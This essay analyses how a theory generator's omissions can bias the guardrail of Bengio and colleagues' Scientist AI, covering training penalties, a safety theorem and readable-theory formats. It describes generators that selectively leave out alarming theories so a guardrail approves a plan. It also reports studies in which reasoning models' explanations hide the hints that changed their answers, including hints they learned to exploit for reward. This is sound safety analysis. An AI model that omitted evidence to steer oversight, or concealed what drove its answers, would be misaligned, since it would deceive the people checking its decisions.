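The error could also sustain itself. Underrating a theory's likelihood makes the generator propose it less often, so the inference machine trains on it less and has less chance to correct the estimate. The error can still be corrected, since a theory with an estimated posterior of 0.2 would come up regularly, and GFlowNet training can be aimed at places where the current approximation is poor. It is most likely to persist for theories whose estimated posterior is close to zero or that the generator has never found.

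Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in the pressure against theories that need a lot of computation. They argue that a theory containing a hidden agent with its own plans would need extra computation, and so would lose to simpler, more honest theories. They may well be right, but the same pressure would also count against a true theory that happened to be complicated.

### Practice with latent statements

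To train the 2026 Predictor on unobserved facts, the Explainer proposes statements that might account for an observation, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Training then adjusts the Predictor according to how well those probabilities help to explain the observation. Bengio and colleagues point out that training directly on observed statements alone would not provide the gradients, or training signals, that drive these adjustments.

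The Predictor therefore gets no direct practice on a statement that the Explainer never proposes, except where the design requires the Explainer to list it, as it does for the statement that someone's claim is true. The Predictor may still handle an omitted statement well, because a single network serves all statements, and the 2026 paper relies on that network to carry meanings over between paraphrases, translations and related claims. Practice on statements about copper pipes should help with brass fittings, but it may help less with a chemical reaction that occurs only in lead pipes after a change of disinfectant.

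If the Explainer often generated statements about the season during training but seldom about the pipes, the Predictor had the least training in estimating the risks of 0.50 and 0.05. The answer of 0.185, which relies on those risks, could then be a worse estimate than 0.03, even though considering the pipes looks more responsible. Because the same Explainer is used in training and at run time, the statements it omits when answering are likely to be ones the Predictor has rarely been trained on.

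The 2026 paper requires that a minimum share of the training weight go to safety-relevant queries, including every kind the guardrail uses. This makes it less likely that the Predictor will be unprepared for a question about lead poisoning. But the requirement doesn't cover the latent statements through which the Predictor learns to answer these questions, so training could include thousands of questions about lead and pair all of them with latent statements about the season.

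The generator and scorer are only partly separate. At run time, the Explainer can't change the Predictor's probability for any statement, but during training it affected how good those probabilities are.

### Which experiments to run

In the 2025 design, the generator can also affect which data are collected next. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system to suggest experiments, favoring those expected to reveal the most about which theory is right. They calculate this expected information gain from the theories in the system's posterior, so if the generator omits a theory, a useful experiment can look worthless.

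The operator of the dam could check whether the water seeping out is cloudy. Internal erosion would cloud it with soil, whereas heavy rain, a faulty gauge or a clogged drain would leave it clear. Suppose these predictions are certain. With all four theories on the list, the check has an expected gain of about 0.47 bits, because it would settle whether the dam is eroding internally. If internal erosion is left off the list, every remaining theory predicts clear water, so the expected gain is zero and gives the system no basis for suggesting the one check that could reveal the omission.

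The scorer can't correct this, because it would calculate both gains correctly. But people choose which experiments to run, and a dam engineer would probably look at the water anyway. If the water were cloudy, no theory on the list could explain why.

### When to stop looking

Any search for theories must end before it covers every possibility. The 2025 design lets the system vary how long it spends on explanations and arguments at run time, so something must determine when it stops.

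Suppose the generator draws theories about the dam at random, each with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. Internal erosion has a posterior of 0.1, so the chance of missing it in 50 draws is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If poor training has reduced its frequency to one in a thousand, the chance of missing it rises to about 95%. In both cases the list may stop growing after a few draws, so a long run without new theories shows only that the generator is unlikely to propose another soon, not that the search is complete.

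The draws of truth values in the 2026 design carry a similar risk. If a statement has a 10% chance of being true, ten draws will all come out false about 35% of the time. The answer then leaves out what would happen if the statement were true, even though the Explainer proposed the right statement and the Predictor gave it the right probability. Calculating the result for both cases and weighting each by its probability avoids the problem for one statement, but the number of cases doubles with each further statement.

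A stopping rule does more damage if it depends on the answer. Suppose the system draws theories about the dam one at a time and approves the plan as soon as the estimated risk is below 5%. If the first theory is heavy rain or a faulty gauge, the estimate is 1% or 2%, and the search ends with an approval. If the system draws theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, this happens 70% of the time. The full list gives a risk of 16%, so the guardrail should always block the plan. These wrong approvals happen even though every score is correct and the generator isn't biased towards any theory.

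The opposite rule lets the system stop early only to block a plan. It always blocks this plan, but it would also block some safe plans when an alarming theory came up first. Fixing the amount of search before seeing any estimate avoids both biases, though it doesn't make the search complete.

A small error estimate isn't a good reason for the system to stop looking for theories. Bengio and colleagues distinguish missing a good theory altogether from finding it but getting its details wrong. For the second problem, they suggest putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and making the guardrail stricter when the intervals are wide. But an interval based on the theories already found can be narrow even when an important theory is missing.

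| Decision point | Effect on the conclusion | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Which rival theories to propose | The weight of an omitted theory goes to the others, and the answer can move either way | Add a plausible missing theory and score the longer list |
| Which interpretations of harm to propose | In an "at least one" test, an omission can only make the guardrail more permissive | Compare the list with interpretations that people wrote independently |
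| Which latent statements to use at run time | The answer moves by the amount of the Predictor's incoherence | Answer the same question through different statements and compare |
| How to link the statements | A missing link can treat related events as independent | Repeat the calculation with each statement depending on all earlier ones |
| Which theories and statements appear in training | The scorer may misjudge those it has rarely practised with | Test the scorer on problems with known answers that involve rarely proposed theories |
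| Which experiments look informative | The experiment that would reveal an omission can appear worthless | Run some experiments chosen without using the proposed theories |
| When to stop searching | Stopping as soon as the risk looks low favours approval | Fix the amount of search in advance, then extend it and see whether the answer changes |

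## Judging whether omissions are accidental, inherited or directed

An omission has the same influence on the conclusion whatever its cause, but the cause determines how to fix it. More search helps if the generator missed the theory by chance. It helps much less if the generator learned from text that hardly mentions the theory, and it may not help at all if the generator omits it because of the conclusion the theory supports.

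### Three causes

An omission is accidental when the search could easily have found the theory but happened not to. For example, a theory missing from the first fifty draws may appear in the next fifty. Accidental omissions are most likely for theories that the generator seldom proposes.

An omission is inherited when the generator learned it from its training data. If engineers write up faulty thermometers more often than blocked pipes, a generator trained on their reports will tend to propose faulty thermometers and omit blocked pipes.

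An omission is directed when it happens because of its effect on the conclusion. This doesn't require a human-like motive. If developers rewarded a generator each time the guardrail approved a plan, training would favour lists that leave out alarming theories. A saboteur could produce the same behaviour, as could a goal the generator learned from human writing.

Selective omission means leaving out theories in a pattern that shifts conclusions in one direction, whatever the cause. A directed generator omits selectively, but so does the generator trained on thermometer reports, because it will underestimate the danger at one plant after another.

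The causes can also combine. When poor training cut the frequency of internal erosion to one in a thousand draws, habit and chance together gave a 95% probability of missing it in 50 draws. That probability falls to under 1% with 5,000 draws, so a longer search can overcome a mild habit, though not realistically one that has cut the frequency to one in a billion.

### The pattern each cause leaves

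| What the assessor changes | Accidental | Inherited | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search with new random choices | Different theories go missing | The same theories go missing | The same theories go missing while the stakes stay the same |
| Search for longer | The gap usually closes | The gap closes slowly, if at all | The gap may stay open |
| Use a generator trained on different text | The gap may close by luck | The gap closes if that text covers the theory | The gap closes unless the new generator has the same bias |
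| Reverse the conclusion that the theory supports | No consistent effect | The theory stays missing | The theory reappears |

The last row distinguishes habitual omissions from directed ones. A blocked pipe is the alarming explanation at the reactor, but it could be the reassuring one at a plant where a drop in flow might mean a toxic leak. A generator that has little information about blocked pipes would omit them at both plants, while one that is biased towards approval would omit them only at the reactor.

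A single omission can't support this kind of comparison. Suppose an assessor learns that the generator left out the blocked pipe, and starts with these estimates:

| Cause | Probability before | Chance it would omit the pipe | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 47% |
| Inherited | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 51% |
| Directed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 2% |

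A directed generator would almost certainly have omitted the pipe, but ordinary generators often omit it too, so the omission only raises the probability that the generator was directed from 1% to about 2%. The assessor also can't tell whether the omission was accidental or inherited. Telling the three causes apart takes many cases, chosen in advance so that each cause would produce different results.

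### How strongly training penalises an omission

Training should discourage omissions of every kind, and in an idealised case we can calculate how much. Suppose a generator proposes theories in exact proportion to their posteriors, except that it never proposes the omitted ones. Each remaining theory then appears 1 ÷ (1 − m) times as often as it should. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common training penalty, takes the logarithm of this ratio and averages it over the theories the generator proposes. The ratio is the same for all of them, so:

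penalty = −ln(1 − m)

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Omitting 10% of the posterior costs 0.105 nats, and omitting half costs 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. For the dam:

| Omitted | m | Penalty in nats | Change in the estimated chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 0.1 | 0.105 | −0.082 |
| Clogged drain | 0.2 | 0.223 | −0.035 |
| Clogged drain and internal erosion | 0.3 | 0.357 | −0.146 |
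| Heavy rain and internal erosion | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.028 |

The penalty depends only on the omitted mass, not on what the omitted theories predict. In the table, the omission with the largest penalty is the least harmful, while the one with the smallest penalty halves the estimated risk. When the omitted mass m is small, the penalty is close to m. A guarantee that a risk is below one in a million can fail because of an omitted mass of about one in a million. The penalty for that omission would be about a millionth of a nat, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary training noise.

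The penalty can also be real but do little to correct the omission. Suppose the generator proposes internal erosion once in a thousand draws, when the right frequency is one in ten. The penalty is then about 0.100 nats, almost the same as for never proposing it. The push towards proposing erosion more often is the slope of the penalty against the log-odds of proposing it, which is about 0.005. That slope is about 400 times smaller if the generator proposes erosion only once in a million draws, and zero if it never does.

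The forward version of the divergence is much stricter about omissions. It averages over the full posterior instead of over the generator's proposals, and it becomes infinite if there is any theory with posterior probability above zero that the generator can never propose. But training on it requires samples from the full posterior, which would already include the missing theories.

Language models learn from human text by minimizing a forward divergence, which pushes them to cover what people have written, roughly as often as people wrote it. This training doesn't directly reward covering a good theory that nobody wrote down.

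### How a GFlowNet can miss a theory at zero loss

GFlowNets, the networks that learn to propose theories in proportion to prior times likelihood, show the same problem in their training loss. If the network can build each theory in only one way, a standard training rule called trajectory balance gives a theory t this loss:

loss(t) = [ln Z + ln q(t) − ln R(t)]²

Here q(t) is how often the network produces theory t, R(t) is the theory's prior times its likelihood, and Z is a single number that the network also learns. If the loss is zero for every theory, then q(t) = R(t) ÷ Z. The frequencies must add up to one, so Z must equal the sum of R(t) over all theories, and q is the exact posterior.

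In practice, training measures the loss only on theories it visits. The reactor's two theories have products of 0.08 (the faulty thermometer) and 0.12. If the network produces only the faulty thermometer, that theory's frequency is 1, and the network can learn Z = 0.08. The loss on that theory is then zero, although 60% of the posterior is missing.

A single training visit to the blocked pipe would reveal the gap, since the loss there would be about 53 if the network had given it a frequency of 0.001.

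In principle, one could also detect the omission from Z, which is 0.08 but should be 0.20. The logarithm of 0.20 ÷ 0.08 is 0.916, which equals the penalty −ln(1 − 0.6). But calculating the correct Z requires adding up the products for all the theories, including the missing ones.

Malkin, Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues (2023) connect the two penalties in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*. When a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, the average update to the network is in the same direction as one that reduces the reverse divergence. This training therefore does little to raise the probability of theories that the network almost never produces. They also point out that a GFlowNet can learn from samples that came from elsewhere without the statistical reweighting that makes some other methods unstable. Developers can train it on randomly altered theories or on theories that people wrote.

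Such exploration makes accidental omissions rarer, but the loss can help only after exploration reaches the missing theory. Bengio and colleagues illustrated this difficulty in 2025 by comparing the generator to a poorly sighted climber looking for mountains.

### When the habit is in the prior

Many current systems use a language model as the generator, which makes inherited omissions more likely. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ModelSMC. A language model writes and revises simulator programs, and the system weights each program by how well it explains the data. The paper proves that, in an idealised version, averages over the programs approach the correct posterior averages as the number of programs grows.

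The proof assumes that every program with a posterior probability above zero has some chance of being proposed. Language models usually give almost any string a nonzero probability, so this assumption is easy to satisfy formally. But a chance of one in 10³⁰ is enough to satisfy it, and a program with that chance would almost certainly never be proposed in any run a laboratory could carry out.

ModelSMC also takes its prior from the language model, by defining a program's prior as the probability that the model would write it. Suppose the reactor's operators did the same, and their language model seldom thought of blocked pipes:

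| | Prior based on experience | Prior taken from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of blocked pipe | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Posterior of blocked pipe | 60% | 1.2% |
| Estimated chance of overheating | 18.4% | 1.3% |

In the last column, the blocked pipe is on the list, the scorer has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the system records an omitted mass of zero. The guardrail still approves the run, almost as if the pipe were missing, because the generator's habit now lowers the pipe's prior instead of keeping it off the list. To detect this kind of influence, an assessor needs a prior that doesn't come from the generator.

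*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) keeps the prior more separate from the generator. Its guarantees rest on a fixed prior, and a language model proposes candidate programs for approximating the posterior. The paper correctly notes that the quality of these proposals affects efficiency but not the guarantees for the exact posterior. However, the system acts on the approximation, and those guarantees don't limit how far the approximation can be from the exact posterior.

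### How varied the proposals are

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect inherited gaps. It builds on work by Kalai and Vempala (2024), who linked the rate at which language models invent facts to the number of facts that appear only once in their training data. Under that work's assumptions, a model assigns essentially no probability to true statements missing from its training data.

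The 2026 paper relaxes those assumptions. It adds a small frontier of conjectures that are plausible given the data but not settled by it, and derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to false conjectures on that frontier. If the limit holds for real models, a generator can't keep making more discoveries without also proposing more false conjectures. This is a good argument for letting the generator propose freely and scoring its proposals strictly. It also suggests that training a language model to avoid unsupported claims could remove theories that were worth scoring.

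In an early measurement of how often a model repeats itself, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on a topic. Only about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates. The model is now old, and the number left depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates. Still, a generator that repeated itself at that rate would need twenty attempts on average for each new theory, and more as the list grew.

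Repetition within one model could be a quirk of that model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 25 language models by asking each one 50 times for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Chance alone wouldn't make 25 models agree like this. Shared training text is a likely reason, and similar fine-tuning may contribute. A metaphor doesn't have to fit data, though, so a scientific generator that receives feedback from experiments could behave quite differently. If scientific generators also agree this closely, adding a second language model may leave the same hypotheses missing.

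### Generators that receive feedback from data

Several systems from 2026 divide their work similarly enough to the Scientist AI to be informative. Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) is the clearest case because its language model only proposes theories. The system uses Bayes' rule to weight a finite list of candidate models and picks experiments for which their predictions differ. If the best candidate's prediction error is too large, the system prompts the language model for more candidates and gives it the data and, where available, the current list and its errors.

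One of Murphy's benchmarks, ChemBench, contains 57 simulated chemical reactions. Nine follow standard mechanisms and 48 combine several. The agent has to find a formula that predicts the reaction rate from seven inputs, including temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. Its first list of candidates contains nine standard mechanisms and up to 12 proposals from the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The list can never hold more than 24 candidates.

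The agent's predictions improved considerably faster than those of the other methods Murphy tested. In one run that he shows in detail, poor fit triggered requests for new theories after 6 and 15 measurements. The second request produced a formula that sharply reduced the error. The list had lacked that formula until then, so the early posterior was divided among inadequate theories. The omission was at least partly repairable, since the same language model found the formula once it had more data and a record of what had failed.

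A theory can also be dropped after the generator has proposed it. In that run, the agent cut its list from 14 candidates to 6 because the leading one fitted well. Murphy acknowledges that such cuts can discard a model that would have become useful later.

These results don't show how often omissions are inherited. The starting list seems to include the same nine mechanisms the benchmark is built from, so the language model gets a lot of help. Murphy scores predictions rather than recovery of the true formula. He also didn't systematically compare language models, which would best separate one model's tendencies from the difficulty of the task.

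A poor forecast doesn't prove that a theory is missing. In a benchmark of simulated nerve cells, Murphy gave several versions of the agent the same experimental history and models proposed by the language model. On one cell, the version that modelled random fluctuations and averaged over the parameters had an error of 0.38, while a simpler version had an error of 7.41. Because the proposed models were the same, the difference came from how each version used them.

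*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026) uses a similar loop, in which a numerical program weights the proposed families of models and reports the remaining errors to the language model. On four benchmarks, this method predicted better than competing language-model methods and recovered the exact formula more often. Tests without the numerical feedback supported its importance. Such feedback can correct a language model's habit of omitting a theory if the omission makes the proposed models fit the data noticeably worse.

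An assessor also needs to know whether a failure came from the list of hypotheses or from the experiments. *Unsatz* (2026) makes this possible by building each simulated world as a program in the same language that the AI agent uses for its hypotheses, so the true theory can always be written in that language. When an agent fails, researchers can fit the true program to the data the agent collected. If it fits well, and clearly better than the agent's answer, the agent had enough evidence and missed the structure. Otherwise, better hypotheses alone might not have been enough.

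### Whether language models can leave familiar theories behind

In the position paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that some omissions have a deeper cause than habit. He accepts that language models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and increasingly good at deduction, which derives consequences from premises. But he says they lack a mechanism for abduction, the step that creates new premises.

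Zahavy's main example is general relativity. *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation with commentary, presents the argument that Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors that could have guided a search. The known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained with an unseen planet called Vulcan. Einstein instead began by imagining what acceleration would feel like. Zahavy concludes that text alone isn't enough, and that a machine would need a model of the physical world in which it could run such thought experiments.

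The planet Vulcan is an example of an inherited hypothesis. Astronomers who had learned Newton's theory kept it and looked for an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit. If Zahavy is right, a language model in their place would never have reached Einstein's alternative, however many theories it proposed.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up Zahavy's question but casts doubt on whether his three kinds of reasoning cover all the ways new mathematics arises. It develops four routes to new rules and leaves open whether each is a kind of abduction.

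In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested one part of the claim by giving language models incomplete mathematical structures and asking for the missing part. In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between two one-element sets, and the natural completion also has one element. Extra rules limit the hidden set to three elements and require an operation that swaps some of them. The only structure that satisfies the rules keeps one element fixed and swaps the other two.

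Three commercial models gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across 14 models and 259 puzzles, the excluded completion appeared in only one of 13,300 answers. The models also passed all 54 control trials, in which the rules required the natural completion, so they weren't simply avoiding it.

This is strong evidence that a model's default answer need not limit what it can produce. It doesn't refute Zahavy, because the test's rules excluded the default and fixed the form of the answer. Astronomers had no such rule forbidding hidden planets. Shi and colleagues also distinguish their test from the broader problem of proposing the constraints and the space of answers.

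When a theory is missing, an assessor may be wrong to conclude that the generator couldn't propose it. If the theory appears once someone excludes the usual explanations, the generator could have proposed it all along but left it out because it usually favors those explanations.

### The argument that training won't select dangerous Predictors

Better search addresses accidental omissions, and different training text addresses inherited ones. To rule out directed omissions, we need a reason to think training doesn't produce generators that serve a goal. The closest we have is a theorem about the Predictor, the scorer in the 2026 Scientist AI design.

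Bengio and colleagues let the designers choose a harmful event. A Predictor counts as dangerous if letting it answer behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never letting it answer. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so it can produce many different Predictors. The paper sorts them into loss bands, each containing Predictors with about the same training loss.

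Two quantities matter. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start of training. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that fraction in any band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most C_bad times its starting value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

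The result is useful only if R_shell and C_bad are small enough. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is instead a trillion, the limit is 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice, but offer informal arguments that both are small.

For R_shell, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C_bad, they argue that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could therefore favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, through some feature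 that happens to correlate with both danger and good predictions.

This is a reasonable argument against a hidden goal that arises by chance. It is weaker when many errors share a source, such as an omitted hypothesis. Suppose the Explainer, the generator in this design, never proposes that flattery makes vulnerable users more dependent. The guardrail could then misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one training run in a thousand produced this gap, the relevant fraction would be about 0.001.

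Bengio and colleagues present the independent errors only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume them. They also warn in appendix B that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss. Omitting an improbable danger could be such an error, since in the idealised case it raises the loss by only about m nats.

### Whether the theorem covers the generator

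The safety argument is stated for only one component, the Predictor. But unless they say otherwise, Bengio and colleagues use "prediction" to mean the system's full answer, including an answer averaged over the Explainer's statements. On that reading, a harmful combination of Predictor and Explainer counts as dangerous, and the theorem's algebra still works.

The arguments that the limit is small don't apply as easily to the Explainer. They require a training objective whose only perfect solution is the ideal posterior, and an update rule that never rewards consequences. The paper imposes these conditions on the Predictor's training but doesn't specify an objective for the Explainer's. If developers rewarded the Explainer for proposals that users found convincing, it could learn to omit unwelcome statements even if the Predictor met every condition.

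Appendix C comes closest to filling this gap. Under its rule, any learned component that chooses which tools to call should be judged by whether it improves the Predictor's training objective, not by whether it achieves effects in the world. The same rule could naturally be extended to the Explainer. The Explainer would then lose reward for an omission that made the combined answer worse on a training question, and would gain nothing by steering decisions.

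A generator built from a pretrained language model raises a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor should not start from such a model, although they suggest experiments that do. Their case for a small R_shell assumes that training starts from an unstructured, essentially random network, which would be very unlikely to pursue a complex goal. A pretrained language model doesn't meet that assumption. They also warn that learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives.

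The theorem itself would still hold for a pretrained starting point, but R_shell would have to describe that starting point, and it could be much larger. Appendix B has a term for this. It limits the fraction of dangerous Predictors in a band to:

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

The term d_B Ψ_B measures how rare dangerous Predictors would be under a neutral starting distribution. N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that could produce the harm, K_B(t) measures how far training can accidentally concentrate on dangerous Predictors, and K_B^μ measures how much the actual starting point favours them. If d_B Ψ_B were 100 and the other terms were zero, the limit would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If pretraining then raised K_B^μ to 95, the limit would rise to 0.7%. Nobody has measured K_B^μ for a language model.

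Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the training data to steer the system, so their theorem would not apply if a saboteur had removed reports of blocked pipes.

A developer could bring the generator closer to the theorem's conditions by training it from scratch on data that distinguish claims from facts and basing its reward only on prior and likelihood. That would remove the direct incentive for directed omission, but not the accidental gaps. A generator made from a commercial chat model meets neither condition, because its developers trained it on ordinary human text and then rewarded answers that people liked. Such a generator doesn't necessarily omit theories to serve a goal, but the theorem gives no reason to rule that out.

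## Requiring explicit, human-readable theories

One way to control a theory generator is to make it write its theories in a form that people can read. This helps people find faults in the theories it proposes, but does much less about the theories it leaves out, because a rule about how to write a theory doesn't determine which theories the generator writes.

The requirement that theories be explicit and human-readable is a format rule, which specifies how the generator must write a theory, for example as a causal statement in plain English. An inclusion rule specifies theories or statements that must be on the list. The theory generator in the reactor example could follow the format rule perfectly and still omit the blocked pipe.

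### The case for a readable format

LawZero argues for readable theories because it worries that a scorer might acquire preferences that nobody can see in its weights. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want every prediction to pass through causal claims that the generator has written down. The claims use ordinary words, whose use in many other contexts is meant to fix their meaning. Even if the scorer had such a preference, the system would have to give explicit causal reasons for its answers, which should make the preference easier to discover.

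In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the system computes its answer from the probabilities of the Explainer's statements, so the explanation is also part of the calculation. Training penalises an argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

Suppose a written explanation gives a 20% chance that the dam's drain is clogged, and a 30% chance of a serious leak if it is. The overall chance of a serious leak must then be at least 0.2 × 0.30, or 6%, so an answer of 1% would contradict the explanation. An engineer could also dispute the 20% or ask what evidence supports it. If she were given only the 1% answer, she would have no reasoning to examine.

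### What a reader can't see

The rest of that explanation might give the chance of a leak as 1.4% if the drain is clear, which would make the answer 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.014 = 0.071, or about 7%. The arithmetic is right and each step supports the next. But with internal erosion included, the chance of a leak with a clear drain is 12.5%, and the answer is 16%. The engineer can see the 1.4%, but the explanation doesn't mention that erosion was left out, so she has to think of it herself.

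A format rule also leaves the generator a great deal of choice. If 20 theories satisfy the rule and the list has room for five, there are 20! ÷ (5! × 15!) = 15,504 possible lists. Suppose the 20 theories are equally probable, four of them predict a 50% chance of an accident, and the other 16 predict none. The full answer is 10%, but the lists give quite different answers:

| Alarming theories on the list | Number of lists | Share of lists | Estimated chance of an accident |
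|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,368 | 28% | 0% |
| 1 | 7,280 | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 3,360 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 480 | 3% | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1% | 40% |

A generator that chose theories at random would have a 28% chance of getting past a guardrail with a 5% threshold. A generator biased towards approval could pick one of the 4,368 reassuring lists every time, and a reviewer who checked all five theories would find nothing wrong with them.

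### How people respond to an incomplete list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice that a list is incomplete and allow for what is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The one in this study covered reasons a car might fail to start, and its full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

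Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of the tree. Some saw the full tree, and others saw it with three branches removed. For the second group, cases from the removed branches belonged under "all other problems", so their estimate for that category should have been higher by the removed branches' full share.

| Branches removed | Estimate for "all other problems" | Correct estimate, judging by the full tree | Estimate if people ignored the removed branches |
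|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – | – |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |

The last column shows what a scorer would produce by dropping the removed branches and scaling up the rest, as in the omission calculations for the dam. People's answers for the first shortened tree were very close to these values. They moved only about 16% of the missing probability to "all other problems" in that tree, and about 28% in the second. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see.

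Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity in experienced garage mechanics. The mechanics did better than the students, but they still raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. The study also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree split it into two. This resembles counting one theory several times, except that here people made the error in their heads.

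Later research supports the main finding. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which calls it pruning bias, found that participants who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Expert reviewers should therefore help but are unlikely to remove the problem.

Psychologists have disagreed about why this happens. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability). They may think of a cause but place it under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

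To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and observed separately which causes people came up with and how they sorted them. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity could add to it. Because of this ambiguity, the shift towards the visible branches in the 1978 numbers may partly reflect how people sorted causes, not just which ones they forgot. For example, someone might remember starter motors but put a dead one under "battery".

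Most of the participants knew something about cars. Someone reviewing a list of theories in an unfamiliar science may find it harder to think of what is missing, and an AI that writes clearly might seem more credible than a diagram. Both are reasons to expect a larger bias, although these experiments didn't test AI-written lists.

### Explanations that omit what changed the answer

A readable explanation can also leave out what produced the answer. The best evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

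The explanations usually didn't mention the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of completeness. Rewarding models for correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgment modestly before it levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

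Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, drawn from nine families, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint for a total of 41,832 runs. Rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The highest rates are a real improvement on the earlier figures, but even the best model omitted the decisive hint about one time in ten.

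Acknowledgment rates also depended on the kind of hint. Young found the lowest rates for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for sycophancy hints (53.9%). Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An overseer who tested only harmful hints would have thought the explanations were almost complete.

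Which text people read also matters. In a keyword search, Young found signs of acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares each model's thinking with its answer. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it in the answer. That may be so, but a final answer is usually a summary, and a keyword count can't distinguish suppression from brevity.

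These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that changed the model's answer. The paper tests small language models by telling them that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, then examines the cases where a model switches to that answer. The professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option B, find a good argument for it, and choose it because of that argument. A written explanation that gave the argument but left out the professor would then be accurate.

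This is a fair reason not to call every omission dishonest, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model considered option B. A theory generator can likewise describe every theory it proposes accurately without revealing what led it to those theories and not others.

The Scientist AI should have an advantage over these models because it calculates its answer from the written statements, so an unmentioned influence would be less able to affect the final step. Such an influence could still affect which statements are chosen, and the calculation takes that choice as given.

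### When a format can be searched completely

A format can prevent omissions if it allows so few theories that a computer can score them all. Researchers often write causal theories as directed acyclic graphs, in which each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Five labelled nodes can form 29,281 such graphs.

We can calculate the number for n nodes, a(n), from the numbers for smaller graphs. Every such graph has at least one node with no arrows coming in. Choose k of these nodes. The other n − k nodes can form any of a(n − k) graphs, and each of the k(n − k) possible arrows from the chosen nodes to the others may be present or absent. This counts a graph more than once if it has several nodes with no incoming arrows, so the formula alternately adds and subtracts to correct the total:

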